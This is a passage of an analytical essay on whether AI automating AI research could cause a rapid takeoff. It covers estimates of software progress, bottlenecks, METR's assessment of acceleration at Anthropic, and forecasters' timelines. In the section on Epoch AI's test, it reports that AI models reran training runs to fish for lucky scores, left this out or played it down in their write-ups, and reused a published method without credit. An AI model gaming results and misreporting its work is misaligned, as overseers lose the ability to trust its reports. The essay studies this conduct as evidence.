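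The pace of software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and gives a central estimate of about tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the OpenAI calculation would raise *r* to about 2.0, but after the two-thirds cut it would still be only about 0.7.

Some of that progress may come from using more computation rather than from new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation to reach the same performance in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000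 times. If this is right, labs have gained a great deal from running a few old ideas on ever more chips, and those gains would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and much of the remaining progress probably comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

Forethought's 60% therefore looks somewhat high to me as a chance that software progress would accelerate without more chips.

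The most directly relevant estimate, based on OpenAI's growth, is just under 1 before accounting for scarce computing power. The best-measured estimate, from chess, is lower. Epoch AI's article also leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold within a year.

### How many years of progress might fit into one

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of *r* to simulate what happens after a lab fully automates its research. They assume that the number of chips stays fixed and that the AI can initially replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives the lab 900 times as much research labour.

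In Davidson and Houlden's economic model, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the speed of software progress by about 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by about 2.8, for a combined speedup of about 15. This is less than 900 (30 times 30) because the AI copies duplicate work and have to share computing power for experiments. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speedup of about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because earlier AI will probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

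They also had to guess where progress would stop. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 years of learning, while the first AI able to automate research might need 10<sup>28</sup> to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times more efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to 1 million times. AI could go further, because it can study better material, and far more of it, than a person can in a lifetime. For these advantages, they multiply the gain by another 10,000 to 10 billion.

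The ceiling is therefore 6 to 16 factors of ten away. The combined effect of more chips and better software has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. The results were:

| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
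|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This time, progress would start from AI that already matches human researchers.

The three-year result depends little on whether *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so if software improved eight times as fast for a year, with no further acceleration, that would bring four years of overall progress. The feedback is also weak at their median values. The exponent corresponding to λ is only 0.3, so at an *r* of 1.2 each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before. If *r* were 0.7 throughout, each doubling would take 9% longer than the one before, and the lab would still make nearly two years of progress in the first year. Even a feedback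 loop that gradually dies out could therefore leave a lab with much less time than it had planned for.

Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder. It generally requires *r* to stay favourable for a long time and the ceiling to be more than ten orders of magnitude away. The ceiling is the least certain number in the simulation, because it comes largely from asking people how much more efficient than a brain AI could become. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author accepted that the range for the ceiling should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

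The simulation holds the number of chips fixed, which makes its forecast more conservative, since labs would probably keep adding them. Other assumptions make the forecast less conservative. The simulation starts with a sudden jump to full automation, though a version in which AI takes over gradually gave similar results. It also leaves out any pause for people to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. At the median speed, a lab that paused for a month would give up eight months of software progress at today's pace, so a lab with close competitors might be reluctant to pause.

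## What could slow the feedback loop

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 900 times as much research labour speeds up software progress only about eightfold. Sceptics think the gain would be even smaller, or would soon run out. They point to slow experiments, long training runs, work that only people can do, and AI's poor research judgement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why one obstacle could be enough to slow the feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms, so the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these two links. For example, if a 10% improvement in algorithms makes AI 5% more capable, and AI that is 10% more capable finds improvements 6% faster, then a 10% improvement speeds up the search for the next one by only about 3%. If the strength of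 either link fell to zero, the loop would stop.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab suddenly had far more researchers but no more chips, its progress would depend on how well extra thinking could replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from hiring a hundredth driver, so for cars and drivers σ is close to 0. When σ is above 1, more of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is added.

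Suppose that thinking and computing power start out equally important, and that a lab gets 900 times as much research labour on the same chips. The standard formula gives very different results depending on σ:

| σ | Growth in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2 | 240 times |

At a σ of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double the lab's effective effort.

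Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on hiring and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing, labs used about 2.6% more computing per employee. This suggests that labs can easily replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse.

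But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment at nearly full scale needed more and more chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet labs were spending a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate was now −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that is right, a million extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

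Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. The first fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. The second depends on how much computing power each lab used for research, which they assumed was always a third of what the lab used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments a lab could run never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

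The main reply to this objection is that better researchers can learn more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. AI that predicted large-scale results from small ones better than people do would therefore loosen the limit without new chips. But some improvements are hard to judge from small tests. The transformer's advantage over an older design, for example, grew with the size of the training run, so a small test would have greatly understated its value.

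### Training takes calendar time

A lab that finds a better training method still has to train a model with it, and training from scratch takes months. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) treat this delay as a possible bottleneck, although they think labs could work around it.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds. A better method for the main training run takes months to have an effect, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. The quickest loops probably run out of improvements soon, because rewriting an AI's tools doesn't change the AI itself.

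The growth equation for software leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, which is one reason it can reach infinity within months. Real growth could only do this if each round were shorter than the last, with the length shrinking quickly towards zero. If every round took at least a month, at most twelve would fit into a year.

Even twelve rounds in a year could make AI software about 4,000 times more efficient, if each round doubled its efficiency. Forethought also points out that AI research would be dangerously fast at ten times its old speed, even if it never accelerated further.

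Labs can also shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that retraining wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. But a lab can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a run and to improve the model. If training becomes four times as efficient, the lab can train an equally good model in a quarter of the time, or give the next model four times as much effective training in the same time.

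Suppose each new model brings a fourfold gain in training efficiency, and a lab uses each gain to halve the length of the next run and double its effective training. If the first run takes three months, the first five take just under six months in total. This is a very fast takeoff by ordinary standards, but the first run alone lasts longer than the "weeks" in the most extreme forecasts. A takeoff of a few weeks would have to rely mainly on improving existing models, through further training or better tools.

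### Work that AI can't do

Computer engineers have long known that speeding up part of a job has limited value. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the work that becomes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part 30 times as fast, the project takes 13 days. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed ten times.

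The ceiling on the speedup rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work, from 20 times when AI can do 95% of the work to 100 times at 99%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model where technical progress separately increases the research AI does per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency eventually adds little because those human tasks limit the pace, while greater capability raises the ceiling.

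Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks would slow this feedback loop in the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect growth from AI to trail off as the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* accepts that such bottlenecks matter but argues that AI could offset them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

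Nobody has a good figure for the share of AI research that AI can't yet do. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Applying Amdahl's law would also require knowing how much time each task takes. Some human work, such as reviewing results before the next experiment begins, remains because the lab chooses to keep it. A lab in a close race could increase its maximum speedup by dropping the review.

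### Research judgement

AI seems to be weakest at deciding what to try and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

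The engineering went better than expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. The agents' initial ideas also resembled those of the human authors.

The agents then abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's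 GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers acknowledge that labs might make much of their progress by raising well-defined scores, without this kind of open-ended research.

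*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that did have a well-defined score. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a model after its main training run. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method designed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that method, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

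Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied older techniques to get this result. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own. A lab would have to check such results by hand, which would use up some of the time that AI had saved.

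The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

These scores are limited evidence because the test covers only one method. The researchers also chose a published success, which many human teams would presumably have failed to match too. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its failure. But newer models also show weak judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch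 AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### The case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas become harder to find, and that AI progress has required exponentially growing resources. Labs may therefore need better AI just to maintain their current pace. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" and says he could be wrong.

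Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their rough calculation shows a much smaller gap than the chart does. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

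The loop would then need to strengthen by less than a factor of two, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. The estimate is very loose, but it makes Naam's 5 to 10 look more like one end of a range than a settled result. Two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, add that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming (2026).

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the concern that a lack of good training data could hold AI back, citing a 2025 paper by Ege Erdil and others. A faster algorithm doesn't help much if a lab has no suitable examples for teaching the skill it wants. Erdil also co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, the survey whose mixed estimates of *r* leave it unclear whether the feedback loop would run away.

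### Patel's answers

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that AI is of limited use at work because it can't learn as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says he changed his mind within three months and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Patel's main argument is that AI research needs less judgement than sceptics suppose. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, without being able to pose deep questions of its own. Mathematicians may find this unsatisfying because they want to understand why a result is true, but AI labs mainly want to know whether a method works. Patel thinks the labs would gain enormously from a tireless system that combines known ideas and tries everything. He cites a researcher friend who believes people could have invented the transformer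 two years earlier from ideas already available.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses the objection that AI is nowhere near this useful in ordinary jobs. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI that was good only at AI research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, and that the resulting systems would be much better at everything else.

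Another critic objected that someone has to turn a vague goal such as "intelligence" into a score that AI can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good scores already exist. Labs can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods developed to improve one score also tend to help with other tasks, as the transformer did after its inventors built it for translation.

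Patel and a Princeton student compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in models' main training runs than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields, so the finding supports Erdil less than it may seem to. Forethought considered the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, but doubts that a shortage of data would stop progress from accelerating.

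Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much computing power it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a finished proof without training anything, but a lab can test a training method only by training a model with it. Agents have already beaten a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small model, where each attempt takes little computing power. They did badly in Epoch AI's test, where they had a clear score but each attempt used some of their limited chip time. Patel's argument therefore applies best to improvements that show up in small, quick experiments, and computing power and training time remain limits.

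### Weeks or a year

How much these brakes matter depends on the length of takeoff in question. Take a lab that needs three months to train a model from scratch and can automate all but a tenth of its research:

| Brake | In six weeks | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month training runs | No new model from scratch | Four new models, or more if runs get shorter |
| People still do a tenth of the work | At most 14 months of progress at the old pace | At most 10 years of progress at the old pace |
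| Thinking can't replace experiments, and the lab gets no new chips | Almost no speed-up | Almost no speed-up |

Training time and the remaining human work would therefore probably prevent a six-week takeoff but allow a one-year takeoff. The limit from human work is less dependable, because at 99% automation the most progress possible in six weeks rises to more than eleven years' worth.

A strict shortage of computing power would prevent both, but only if σ is close to zero and the lab gets no more chips. The second condition is plausible for six weeks but much less so for a year, since labs are constantly adding chips.

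AI's poor judgement affects when a takeoff starts more than how long it lasts. AI that can't tell a promising idea from a dead end isn't yet as able as a human researcher, so by definition the takeoff hasn't begun. Agents can already do most of the engineering, so once AI acquires that judgement, a lab might go quite suddenly from AI that needs constant direction to AI that can run whole projects.

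## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate covers one company and about a year of faster progress, and most of the key evidence isn't public. Even so, several forecasters have sharply changed their expectations because of it.

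### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

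The team also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, though Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. The scores matter because a lab can use a new model for research long before customers see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting increase in pace look more likely.

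### Two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Other ways of doing the calculation gave quite different answers:

| Calculation | Acceleration since October 2025 |
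|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Under different assumptions, the result ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

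METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the following year look better by comparison. Its models now score so close to the maximum on many benchmarks that the scores are becoming less informative.

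Most of the METR team, though not all, settled on a speedup of "about twice", relying partly on evidence Anthropic wouldn't let them publish. They said that 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where somebody can grade the answer. When Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, the agents did the engineering well but abandoned their best ideas too early. A benchmark index could therefore rise twice as fast while research judgement improved much more slowly.

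### How much of the increase is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other factors probably played a larger part than AI in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, a figure METR calls a guess. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure.

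Two of the interviews show why it is hard to settle how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that setting up a single experiment could once take up to two days, so colleagues skipped some, but that AI now lets them test many more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

For now, AI mostly helps human researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

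METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, whereas sceptics expect constraints such as a shortage of chips for experiments to slow it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic unfortunately redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Readers can examine METR's benchmark analysis but largely have to trust its judgement on how much of the acceleration AI caused and whether anything will soon slow it down.

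METR could still state its main conclusions, including some that Anthropic might not have liked. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

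### Eight times the code

The labs' own figures for AI use are much larger than a doubling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours in total per human workday. That could mean three agents working alongside each person all day, or one agent working round the clock.

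Running time doesn't measure how useful the work was. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than ever, but the company also had far more computing power than the year before. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers.

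Anthropic's closest equivalent is the 26% of its model research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But even if a lab automates three-quarters of its tasks, the remaining quarter still limits how fast it can go, as Amdahl's law shows.

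In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much faster research becomes when researchers produce much more code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest standard model, their output then rises by

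8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 times

He calls this researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.8 is worth as much as having each researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues.

The uplift hardly changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other work, staying between 2.7 and 2.9 in both cases. If coding is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move most of their time to other work and would have to write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they would spend most of their time coding and would need to be only about five times as fast.

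Kwa then considered reasons why eight times the code might be worth less than it seems:

- AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code. Allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If that holds at Anthropic, the uplift is about 2.
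- People write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of the dependencies between a project's tasks.

His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, although he says others at METR disagree. Help with work other than coding would raise the uplift. For example, if AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

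Research also needs chips, which AI labour doesn't supply. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. On these assumptions, eight times as much code, counted as a labour uplift of 2.5, makes research only about 1.7 times as fast.

Asking researchers how much faster they work hasn't given a reliable answer either. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that their output had increased 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a reason to doubt this figure as a measure of uplift: the company would have to value each hour of AI use as much as four hours of work from every technical employee. By October, the average estimate in informal emoji polls of staff was 12 times.

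METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI partly explains that result, so Anthropic's staff probably aren't as wrong, but their impressions could still be far off.

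### From a doubling to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress is a much bigger change than it sounds. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. The growth of training compute hasn't sped up, so software must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute half of all progress, it must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
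2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and only labour has received an extra boost, the boost must be the square of the speed-up in software. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift needed is perhaps 10 times.
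4. As AI gets better, it speeds up researchers further, so progress doesn't stay at twice the old pace. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Cotra asks readers to imagine an uplift of 10 as each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and have to hold meetings. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

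She notes that her figure fits the staff polls surprisingly well, but says the true uplift could be substantially higher or lower. Her figure is much harder to reconcile with other estimates. Kwa's central figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 2.5, and an increase from 2.5 to 10 in about half a year would be extraordinary. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic.

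The estimates differ partly because Kwa worked forwards from the amount of code, while Cotra worked backwards from benchmark scores. Working backwards magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to other values that METR considered possible, assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress:

| Acceleration of overall progress | Acceleration of software progress | Researcher uplift needed |
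|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, which is METR's figure for all developers together, it is close to the uplift Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. In that case, the two methods mostly agree, and there is much less reason for alarm about how far researchers have already sped up.

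### What would break the extrapolation

Cotra's last step matters most, because AI that only held progress at twice the old pace would not produce superintelligence within a year unless superintelligence were already quite close. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to researcher uplift.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the range. It keeps the assumptions of the table above and supposes that ideas don't get harder to find. It then asks how long a lab would need to make the next five years of progress, measured at the old pace:

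| For each year's worth of progress at the old pace, researcher uplift | Starting at 2 times the old pace | Starting at 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 30 months | 43 months |
| doubles | 16 months | 24 months |
| triples | 12 months | 18 months |

The same measured speedup of 2 times could therefore lead to five years of progress in one year or in two and a half. METR assessed the present speed, not the strength of the feedback, so its result doesn't show which row is right. Nobody knows whether five more years of progress would be enough for superintelligence.

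All these times are too short if ideas get harder to find, as they normally do. In the top row, progress would then gradually slow even with AI's help. Published estimates of *r*, the returns to software research, don't settle whether better AI can overcome that effect.

A shortage of computing power could also stop the compounding, and METR's result offers a rough test of how close that limit is. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ, were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double a lab's effective research effort. METR's central estimate is that the pace of overall progress has doubled, which requires software to improve about three times as fast. If that estimate is right and AI labour caused nearly all of the increase, the limit must be higher than a doubling. If overall progress is instead only 1.4 times as fast, software is improving 1.8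 times as fast, which is just within the limit, and Anthropic could be about to reach it.

The extrapolation would also fail if AI kept improving only at tasks with clear answers. Its research judgement then wouldn't improve as much as its benchmark scores, and researchers would spend more of their time on the work AI does badly. A lab or government could also deliberately slow the process.

Cotra's forecast is therefore possible, but it depends on three uncertain claims: that the doubling is real, that AI caused most of it, and that the gains will keep feeding back into AI research at roughly their recent rate. The first two seem more likely than not on METR's evidence, but there is much less evidence for the third.

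### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published the scenario, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates but began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, extending that trend to full automation.

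METR's assessment led to a much larger change five days after it came out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined the doubling with the 80% share for AI and concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7). By that estimate, the real world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This lead is only in the pace of AI research, and it would shrink or perhaps disappear if the true acceleration were 1.4 times.

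Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. A company with SAR would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance of SAR arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

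Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky, has also become much more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Christiano gives about a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government arrives within a year if nobody slows development. In 2018 he gave the same odds for a fast takeoff, but he was forecasting how quickly AI would transform the economy once it began to, and he gave no date.

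Ege Erdil, who has argued that a lack of good training data could hold AI back, is more sceptical. He and Kokotajlo have given probabilities for the same event, which makes their disagreement unusually easy to see:

| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI | by the end of 2027 | likely |
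| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than every human expert | before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than every human expert | before 2029 | about 20% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, without a slowdown | within a year | about 1 in 3 |

These numbers refer to different events, so they can't be placed on a single scale. An AI system could take over AI research while still being worse than the best surgeons or trial lawyers, so the first event could come well before the second. Christiano's event depends on what AI could do against organised human opposition, and a system might meet that condition without beating every expert in every field.

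The first row is the most pressing for a lab, because takeoff begins when AI can do research about as well as people. If that happens in 2027, a lab that releases a major new model every few months has only a handful of releases left to learn from before then. Even Erdil's much lower figure implies a one-in-five chance that AI surpasses every human expert within about two years.

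## Releasing models in steps and learning from each

OpenAI learns from each release through what it calls iterative deployment. A lab releases a model, watches how it fails in real use, fixes what it can, and applies the lessons to the next, stronger model. Engineers in most fields work much the same way.

The method can prevent a disaster only under certain conditions:

- Failures have to appear early, in models too weak to do great harm.
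- People have to be able to recover from the harm that does occur.
- What the lab learns from one model has to apply to the next.
- The lab has to have time to use those lessons before the next model is at work.

A fast takeoff directly threatens the last condition. It also weakens the third, because labs usually learn less from a model about its successor when the two differ greatly.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

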